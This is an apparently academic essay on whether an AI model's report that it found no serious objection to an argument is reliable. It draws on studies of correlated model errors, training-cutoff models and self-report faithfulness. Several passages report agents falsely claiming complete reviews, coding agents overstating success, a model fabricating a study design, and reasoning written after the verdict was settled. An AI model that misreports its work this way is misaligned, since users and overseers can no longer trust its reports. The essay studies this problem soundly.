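The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can each be made true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each on three of the statements. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model found a method that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which grows more slowly than any true exponential. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* also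 lists a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture among the AI results of 2026. That conjecture was that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor at every point, another polynomial map can undo it.

These cases refute the strong form of premise 2, at least for mathematics. They don't show how often a search succeeds, because companies announce their successes. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and a user can't estimate the detection rate without also knowing how often the model failed.

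A model's corpus may also contain objections that the published literature lacks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. If a model has had access to unpublished work, it may be repeating an objection that it seems to have constructed. Outsiders usually can't rule this out, because they can't inspect the corpus.

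### From mathematics to philosophy and policy

A model searching for a mathematical counterexample can often tell when it has found one. It can try hundreds of candidates, check each by calculation or proof, and discard the failures. Developers can also train it on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI says mathematics is such a clear test of reasoning partly because results can be checked. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it, because one could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Getting lucky in this way is of little use to a model that can't recognize the right answer.

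In philosophy, recognizing a good objection is harder than constructing one. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many of the proposals in the Counterexample Game as the human judges did. A model with poor judgment can present a bad objection as serious, or construct a good one and dismiss it. Only dismissing a good objection lowers c, but a user who receives a null report can't tell whether the model has done so.

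Philosophy is easier in another respect, because few objections to a philosophy paper require anything like the number theory behind the unit distance result. A critic can often seriously damage a paper by finding an ambiguous word, an unargued premise or a case the author overlooked, and a model has seen many examples of each. The models in the Counterexample Game attacked definitions that another copy had just written, so they can't have only been repeating published objections to those definitions. It would be surprising if c were zero in philosophy, though nobody has measured it.

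Judging an objection to a policy can require facts that the model lacks. Suppose a government plans to pay hospitals for shortening their waiting lists. A model without retrieval could easily object that hospitals might remove patients from the lists without treating them, because many incentive schemes have gone wrong in this way. Whether the objection is serious depends on how closely the government audits the lists and what happened in places that tried the scheme. Without that information, the model might dismiss a decisive objection as speculative. The search for objections therefore needs retrieval for policy claims, even though it might then become a second survey of the literature.

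The size of c matters more than the fact that it isn't zero. In the earlier example, c was 30%, and the two null reports together left the user 69% confident that a paper faced no serious objection. That confidence would be 65% if c were 10%, and 75% if c were 50%.

### Models that have never seen the refutation

The most direct test of premise 2 would be to take a model whose training text stops at a known date, give it a claim refuted after that date, and ask for objections. For example, researchers could ask a model trained on text from before 1931 for objections to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If it produced a case like Gettier's, it could not have been repeating Gettier.

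In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. They suggest testing whether models like this can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no results for that test.

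In a simpler test, researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, and asked them to write others. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, though far fewer than similar models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and Talkie-1930 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small achievement, but no text from 1930 contains a Python program, so the model must have applied something more general.

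GPT-1900, a smaller model with a cutoff at the end of the nineteenth century, has a physics version. Its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists training steps ending with reinforcement learning for discovery. The card also warns that the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text written after 1900, which would undermine any discovery that version made.

If one of these models failed to find a later refutation, that would tell us little about current models that refute conjectures in number theory, because historical models are weak and recall little even of their own periods. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them about well-known events from before their cutoffs. Under strict scoring, Talkie-1930 answered 34.5% correctly, TypewriterLM, which the researchers had built with a cutoff of 1913, 6.2%, and GPT-1900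 5.6%.

A success would be more informative if no later text had leaked into the training data. Leakage is hard to prevent because old books often carry later introductions and footnotes, and library records sometimes give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues found that their main source sometimes dated a journal by the year of its first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. Their model learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. Talkie-1930 can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern AI systems that transcribe scans of old pages also sometimes insert modern facts.

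Measured leakage is low. Under the more lenient scoring, Luo and colleagues detected it for 0.9% of the later events they asked Talkie-1930 about, and for at most 0.6% with the versions of their own model. But these were famous events, and a single leaked page could invalidate a test of objections. For example, a modern editor's introduction to a philosophical classic may well summarize the later objections to it.

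Tests of the finished model may not reveal such a page. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) describes a model meant to learn only from Chinese texts written before 1840. In the first attempt, a program dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection and then searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. Liu found at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. The new model predicted accounts of events after 1840 clearly less well than accounts of earlier ones, as it should have, but none of Liu's tests on the model exposed the later text that remained.

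Even a perfect cutoff would not settle what counts as a new objection. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912, describes a man who believes the late prime minister's name began with a B. The belief is true, because the late prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it because he thinks it was Balfour. Russell concludes that this isn't knowledge. If a model's training text from before 1931 included this passage, the model could produce something close to Gettier's objection by changing the details. Researchers would have to decide whether the model had invented an objection or applied Russell's, though either would refute the strong form of premise 2.

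A more practical version of the test would use current models and recent papers. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends between the publication of Joshi's paper and that of Levy's reply, give it Joshi's paper, and see whether it constructs Levy's objection. The model would have to work without web access, because it could otherwise find Levy's reply. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had already settled, and only three of the nine included an independent argument.

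The researchers would need many pairs of papers to estimate a detection rate. They would also need judges who could recognize a serious objection that differs from the published one. Otherwise, a model that found a better objection than Levy's would be scored as having found none.

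## Whether the survey and the search miss the same objections

If the survey misses a published objection, the model may still think of it independently during the search and tell the user. In the worked example of 1,000 papers, the search is assumed to catch only 10% of the published objections that the survey missed. The true value of this rate, r, depends on why the survey missed them.

### How one model could miss an objection twice

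Some objections draw on a subject that the corpus barely covers. For example, a historian might have objected to Levy's paper with evidence that members of medieval physicians' guilds kept quiet about remedies they knew were useless. A model trained on little text about guilds is unlikely to know of the historian's article, and just as unlikely to think of guilds when it searches for objections itself.

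The survey and the search can also both miss a flaw in the way a question is usually put. If nearly every text in the corpus is about whether laypeople should trust experts, both will tend to produce reasons for and against trust. Both may miss the objection that "trust" covers both believing what experts say and merely acting on it.

The model could also come across the same objection in its survey and its search and dismiss it both times, because it applies the same standard of seriousness. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. They were also higher, with GPT averaging 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. The AI reviewers were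 different models, and one model's standard presumably varies even less between its survey and its search.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) offers some evidence that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced the answer itself. Models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which of six models had produced each one, and the effect remained after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot. So a model that wrongly dismisses an objection during its survey may well repeat the mistake when it constructs the same objection later.

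Other causes of a missed objection, such as a paywall or an unopened page, affect only the survey. Suppose a survey misses 100 published objections, 60 because the model never opened the text and 40 because it read and dismissed them. If the search catches 30% of the unopened ones and 5% of the dismissed ones, it catches 18 and 2, so r is 20%. If the survey had opened every page, r would be only 5%, because all the remaining misses would be errors of judgment. Improving a survey can therefore make the search that follows less useful, even though the two together miss fewer objections.

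No published study seems to have measured how often one model's survey and search miss the same objection. To measure this, researchers could give a model papers with known published replies, ask it to survey the literature in one conversation and to search for objections closed-book in another, and count the replies it missed both times. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has a similar design for factual knowledge, and distinguishes a model's failure to state a fact from its failure to judge a statement of that fact correctly. For now, the evidence about r is indirect and comes from studies of other shared errors.

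### Wrong answers that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, analyzed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

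However, these percentages are of little use for judging null reports. A model that misses a serious objection can give only one wrong answer, that there is none, so two models that miss the same objection always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure is how often they both miss it.

Forecasting provides slightly closer evidence, because researchers can compare errors on every question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise.

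This overstates what the models share. Both models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which pushes the errors in the same direction even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people ignore the questions and each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. If half the outcomes are yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. So a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 doesn't show that the models share blind spots, although they may.

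Studies of whether verdicts are right or wrong avoid this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better, using pairs with a known right answer. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two sets of instructions, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At these rates, if one of them is wrong about a pair, another has roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too.

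### What ten copies of a model are worth

One model's survey and search share more than two companies' judges do, so several copies of the same model may be a better comparison. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The market's favoured answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

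A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent reports. For k reports whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, the effective number is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. Averaging k independent, equally noisy reports divides the error variance by k. If the errors are correlated, averaging reduces the variance only as much as averaging the effective number of independent reports would. However many reports there are, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1.43 here. The same formula gives 3.5 for Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges and 1.4 for their three strong ones.

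Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to training on people's preferences between answers. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Hossain and colleagues trained small judges with a different method and found that the correlation fell slightly, so the cause remains unsettled. The questions in the betting study also came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which probably made copies of a model err together more often than usual.

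For null reports, r is more useful than the effective number. If the survey and the search each find a share d of the published objections, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

r = d × (1 − ρ)

In the earlier example of 1,000 famous arguments, the survey missed half of the published objections, and after the survey the user was 62.5% confident that an argument faced no serious objection. If the search alone would also find half of the published objections, the correlation has the following effect.

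| Correlation between misses | r | Confidence after both null reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 74.6% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 70.4% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 67.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 64.9% |

The second report raises the user's confidence a little even at a correlation of 1, because the search can still find some unpublished objections. But at a correlation of 0.7, it adds less than half as much as it would if the misses were independent.

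The correlation matters much less for recent papers. The assumptions in the first worked example, where r was 10%, imply a correlation of 0.69. If the correlation were 0.4, r would rise to 36%, but the user's final confidence would rise only from 69.4% to 70.7%, because most of the objections the survey missed were unpublished.

### Hard questions and shared causes

Whether agreement between models is suspicious depends on the choice of baseline, which is disputed. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared their models with ones that choose among the wrong options at random. But one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and some questions are hard for everybody. Even unrelated models would therefore tend to make some of the same mistakes, as two students who have never met tend to fail the same hard exam questions.

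Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. They used a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. When they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

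Their result doesn't show that models err independently, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost no excess agreement, because any question that all of them failed counted as hard. When they added other companies' models, which could answer some of those questions, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. Models on the larger leaderboard also clustered more by developer and family than by accuracy or subject strengths, which suggests that some of the agreement does have a shared cause.

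Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by their small judges' errors. The average correlation between pairs of strong judges barely changed on one set of questions, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But small models' errors may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for stronger models, so this result doesn't refute the objection.

For a user whose survey and search both found no objections, how often the two miss the same objections matters more than why. In an invented example, half of 1,000 published objections are easy to find and half are hard. The survey and the search each find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are independent. The survey misses 50 easy objections and 450 hard ones. The search then catches 45 of each, or 90 of the 500. So r, the share of the survey's misses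 that the search catches, is 18%, although the search finds half of all objections on its own. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.64 between their misses.

The cause does matter to a user deciding whether to try another company's model. That model will probably miss the objection too if the objection is hard for every model, but it may find it at once if the first model has a peculiar blind spot.

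Difficulty also affects how far a measured correlation applies to other material. In a benchmark that mixes trivial errors with very hard ones, misses will be highly correlated. The objections that survive refereeing may nearly all be hard, and misses would then be less correlated. The lower correlation would not help the user much, because if every remaining objection were as hard as the hard ones in the example, the correlation would be 0 but r would be only 10%.

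### Flaws that one model finds and another misses

Different models catch different flaws in papers more often than the studies of wrong answers would suggest. Litvak planted the 100 errors in the psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71, but all eleven together caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best system missed. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the other five models together caught about two fifths of the errors that the best model missed.

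Their misses were still far from independent. If they had been independent, Litvak's eleven systems would all have missed about one error in 6,500, given their individual miss rates, but they all missed 7 of the 100. For Nguyen and colleagues' six models, independence would have left fewer than 1% of the errors undetected, but nearly 17% remained.

The contrast with multiple-choice questions comes partly from the task. A multiple-choice question often has one especially tempting wrong answer. A long paper has dozens of places to look for flaws, so a model may miss one simply because it focused on other parts, and another model with a different focus can then find it.

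Litvak also scored differently, counting an error as caught if any system mentioned it and not measuring false alarms. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper, including repetitions. Scored the same way, Hossain and colleagues' ten judges would look excellent, because at least one would choose the better response for most pairs. But a user who didn't already know the right answer couldn't tell which judge to believe. Pooling works best when people can recognize a good objection once someone has raised it. They often can when a control group has been deleted, but less often when the objection is philosophical.

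In some respects, one model's survey and search are more like repeated runs of the same model than runs of two different models. Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three times, and the extra runs caught no further errors. In FLAWS, GPT 5 did later find errors that it had missed at first, but the later test used a different request and more lenient scoring, whereas Litvak repeated the run without changing how much randomness the models used. In the betting study, increasing that randomness lowered the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A second attempt is therefore more likely to add something if the user changes the request or the settings.

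A search for objections uses a different request from a survey, but that won't help much if the model tends to overlook a whole class of flaws. All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar weakness when models checked chains of reasoning for planted flaws. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions.

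Many serious objections in philosophy concern something an argument leaves out, such as a premise it needs or a case it doesn't cover. A survey can find such an objection if a critic has published it, because the critic's article describes the gap. If the survey misses the article, the model has to notice the gap unaided during its search, so r is probably lower for these objections than for a contradiction between two passages.

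AI reviewers may also examine the right passage and still miss the objection. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Together, three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but made the same criticism for only 46%. When the researchers paired one criticism from each of two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, against 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this difference arises because the AI reviewers made fewer criticisms, about four per paper on average, compared with about nine for the humans.

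This similarity may already be affecting real reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured what share of the problems raised in one ICLR review also appeared in another review of the same paper. This overlap rose from 12.0% at the 2026 conference to 21.3% at the 2027 one. For these two conferences, it was 4.5 percentage points higher between two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written than between two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, so AI writing may not explain the whole increase. A third review still added an average of 5.5 new problems in 2027, down from 6.1 in 2026.

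Users can reduce the overlap without finding a better model. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating AI agents whose repeated reviews of a paper varied more than those of other automated systems, though less than those of human reviewers. It attributes this variation to each run following a different path through the literature, but did not test that explanation separately.

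The most useful second model may not be the second most accurate. In Litvak's benchmark, Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that cost about $50 per paper, found only 57 errors by itself but added the most to what the best model found. Four of the other systems each found more errors than Refine.ink for 30 cents or less per paper, but the best model had already found more of those errors.

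## Whether the first-person report describes a search that took place

However good a model is at constructing objections, its report that it found none adds no evidence beyond its survey of the literature if it never searched for them. The user can't tell from the report alone whether the model searched, because the wording is the same either way.

### Two conditions on what a model reports about itself

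Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it meets two conditions. The Reference Condition requires the word "I" to refer to the system that produces the statement. The Causation Condition requires the reported state to have helped produce the statement. Šekrst illustrates the second with a tape of a person saying that it is raining. A listener learns nothing about today's weather from the tape, because today's weather had no part in producing the words. One can test for causation by asking whether the statement would have changed if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same.

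Šekrst applied these conditions to models' claims about their own consciousness. She used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers published versions saved throughout training. She put the same 40 items to versions from 66 points in pre-training, and to OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. The items included direct questions, story openings and requests for a diary entry.

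Before post-training, OLMo 2 rarely wrote as an AI in the first person. In 74% of the cases where it did, the prompt had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, so the "I" was a character. After post-training, how the model described itself depended on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. When the prompt asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25.

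Šekrst then traced the denials to the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in Pythia's 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces) of training text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pre-training text, but about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used in its post-training. The people who chose those examples could not inspect the model's internal states, so they would have trained in the same denials whatever those states were. She concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations.

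Extending Šekrst's findings from consciousness to searches is an inference. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she tested no claims about searches. A model could learn "I could not construct a serious objection" from its training examples as a polite way to end an assessment, but she did not count phrases of that kind. A search for objections also usually leaves traces in written reasoning or tool calls, whereas nobody can look up whether a model is conscious. Šekrst accepts that a model's report can depend on an internal state. She cites an experiment in which Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal activations, and the best models reported them about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives.

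The Causation Condition is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If a model would give the first-person null report regardless of what its search found, the ratio is 1. If researchers had measured the ratio for philosophy papers, users could rely on that figure without asking how the model had produced its report. Without that measurement, users have to estimate the ratio from how well models find objections when they search, which is relevant only if the model did search.

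### Claims of checks that never happened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. The researchers gave twelve models five review tasks, one of which was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen a single distinctive line from it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap.

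Agents saw every file in the other 366 runs. Even if they claimed a complete review in all of those, only 47% of such claims were true, so a user can't take a claimed search for objections on trust. But 47% isn't the chance that such a search took place. An agent that skipped one file may have read many others, and the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

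The false claims also hid worse reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that saw every file. If agents missed serious objections at the same rates, a report of finding none would raise a user's confidence that none exist from 50% to 76% if the agent had seen every file, but only to 63% if it had falsely claimed to.

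When models left files unread, the stronger ones were no more honest in their reports than the weaker ones. This may be because training rewards work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed such rewards for its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews from the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading.

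The Reference Condition matters when an agent hands work to subagents, which are separate model instances. If the main agent then reports "I tried to construct an objection", it is describing work that another instance did and that it may not have checked. When the researchers required agents to delegate, more runs covered every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

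False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated success. One agent told a user that its change would ensure certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. A report can make many claims, so the error rate per claim must be lower than 37%.

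"I tried to construct an objection and failed" mentions a failure, but it is closer to a claim of completion than to an admission of unfinished work, because it describes a finished search that found nothing. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had models build and improve other software agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A comparable admission about a search for objections would be "I considered two objections and then stopped", which users should find more believable, though less reassuring.

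Models differ greatly in how often they skip a check. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two open-weight models small tables with a missing value that could change the answer. The models could get the value with one tool call and were told not to guess. Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported definite answer in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 made the call every time. When Bronder replayed those 33 cases, Qwen withdrew every answer if the tool returned a value that contradicted it, but none if the tool returned an uninformative reply of the same length. The puzzles were artificial, but the results suggest that giving a model another turn to reconsider its report that it found no objections may achieve little. A user would do better to supply a specific objection and see how the model responds.

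A second model that checks the first one's report may also miss the problem. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared search tools whose output included their limits with tools whose output omitted them. Agents overclaimed much more when the limits were missing. Models acting as verifiers reversed most of their judgments once they saw the fuller output, so the same omission had misled them.

### What written reasoning reveals

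A model can write out a search after it has settled on its answer, so reading its chain of thought may not show whether a search took place. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from their internal activations. They compared the probes with another model that read only the written reasoning.

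On multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could. The model already had the answer available while it wrote text that looked like deliberation. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the reader improved at about the same rate, as expected if the reasoning was producing the answer. GPT-OSS showed a similar but weaker pattern. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts, though not consistently at the same point as the shifts.

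If this carries over to objections, the model is most likely to report a search it didn't do when the claim is famous and it can simply recall a verdict. It is more likely to have actually searched when the paper is new and it has no verdict to recall. A search could also add the most for new papers, because a survey provides the least information about them.

Even when a model does reexamine its conclusion, it may not test it seriously. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematical problem. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many first answers were correct and needed no change. But the reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Likewise, a model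 already inclined to think a paper sound may search for objections and write several paragraphs that only confirm its view.

A model can also find a fault and then ignore it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports trials in which models judged proposed answers and separate trials in which they used them. On logic puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when judging them in isolation. Changing a model's answer by intervening on its internal activations could also change its stated verdict to match. So a model might recognize an objection as serious in isolation and still report that it found no serious objections. Its explanation of why the objection fails might also be written to fit a conclusion it had already reached. Users can guard against this by giving each objection to a new copy of the model, without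 the verdict, and asking how serious the objection is.

### A bare report and a list of failed objections

If the model reports only that it found no objections, the user has nothing to check. A better report lists each objection the model tried and explains why it failed. For Levy's paper, the list might include the objection that Levy begs the question, along with the model's answer. A philosopher could judge whether that answer dismisses the objection too quickly. If the list instead included an objection to the paper's small sample, the user would know that the model had not searched seriously, because the paper has no sample.

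A model's list of objections can also rest on invented details. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 ranked the attacks that hostile reviewers might make on a paper. The model based its ranking on an account of the study's design that it had not checked, and it stated that account as confidently as it stated correct figures. It admitted the fabrication only after the paper's author challenged it.

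Still, a list of objections is harder to fake than a list of files, because a model can list a file it never opened but has to construct or recall an objection to write it down. Even if the model writes the list after reaching its verdict, the user gets real objections to assess. However, the model can choose weak objections or answer a strong one poorly. The list therefore shows the minimum that the model considered, but does not show that it would have recognized a serious objection.

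Keeping a record during a search may improve the search itself. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko et al., 2026) studied search agents that had to find answers meeting several requirements. The agents often treated a task as complete while some requirements remained unresolved. A tracker updated as they worked reduced the share of insufficiently verified answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. A model looking for objections could similarly record each premise of the argument and the objections it had tried against that premise.

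The value of a list depends on what the user believed before seeing it. In the example of 1,000 papers, if the user thought there was a 50% chance that the model had searched, a list that removes this doubt raises the user's confidence from 65.8% to 69.4%. But if the list contains only stock objections, the user should also lower their estimate of how many unpublished objections the search could have found, and the gain may disappear.

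### When the survey comes first

A model's next words depend on all the text before them. If it has just written "no serious objection is known", that sentence becomes part of the prompt for its search. The model may then stop searching sooner, or dismiss an objection it would otherwise have counted as serious.

Agents make poor decisions about when to stop searching. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shopped online and found that they often declared they had searched enough, whether or not they had searched widely. In a harder version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages of products. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a source that returned nothing useful. When their budget was doubled from eight actions to sixteen, agents that knew the budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but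 succeeded no more often. A long search therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stopped because it had run out of promising ideas.

A statement of consensus can have a large effect on a small model. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, took 400 multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly and showed the model three arguments for the same wrong answer. It switched to that answer 35.75% of the time. When they added a line saying that all three perspectives agreed, it switched 81% of the time. They also tested a similar set of arguments and closing line that named the models that had written them. Llama switched 76% of the time when this material came from the user, and about 98% of the time when it appeared as Llama's own earlier messages or as the output of a tool.

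This is worrying for null reports, because a survey in the same conversation is one of the model's own earlier messages, and retrieved pages are the output of a tool. However, the study used a small, old model and measured whether it changed its answers, not whether it abandoned a search. "No serious objection is known" is also much weaker than three arguments for a specific wrong answer. A single dissenter who argued for the right answer reduced the rate of switching by 54 to 73 percentage points. A user who wants a similar effect could have another model argue against the claim first, though its arguments may be wrong.

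Arguments can change a model's answers even without a statement of consensus. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven true, one-sentence arguments for a "yes". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of the questions when they were asked alone and to 60% when the arguments were included. With arguments from a different question on the same kind of topic, it answered yes to 20%, so the content of the arguments mattered. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a good argument should change a model's answer. But a survey of the literature on a popular claim will often be one-sided, and a search that starts from it may repeat that bias instead of testing the claim.

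Users can keep the two tasks apart in several ways, which solve different problems.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Search before surveying, in one conversation | The survey's verdict and retrieved pages, at the time of the search | What the model remembers of the literature, and an influence of the search on the later survey |
| Search closed-book | Retrieved pages, and the temptation to turn the search into a survey | Any earlier survey in the same conversation, and what the model remembers |
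| Search in a fresh session | Earlier messages, including the survey's verdict | What the model remembers, and retrieved pages if the model has web access |

If the model searches for objections before it surveys the literature, the search can influence the survey instead. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which leading agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. A model that has just failed to construct an objection may likewise use the survey to confirm that there is none, and overlook a published one. If the user relies on both reports, it is safer to ask for them in separate sessions.

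A closed-book search, like the later passes in the study of 200 conjectures, removes most of the survey's influence when it is run in a fresh session with only the paper and a neutral request. Without the survey, the model may spend time reconstructing objections that the survey already covers, but it may also reconstruct one that the survey missed. If the claim depends on recent facts, the user can add a neutral summary of them that leaves out critics' conclusions.

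Under any of these arrangements, the model may still tend to accept an argument that the corpus repeatedly describes as sound. The arrangements also don't show that the model searched for objections, so the user still needs a list of what it tried.

### Whether the model counts its evidence twice

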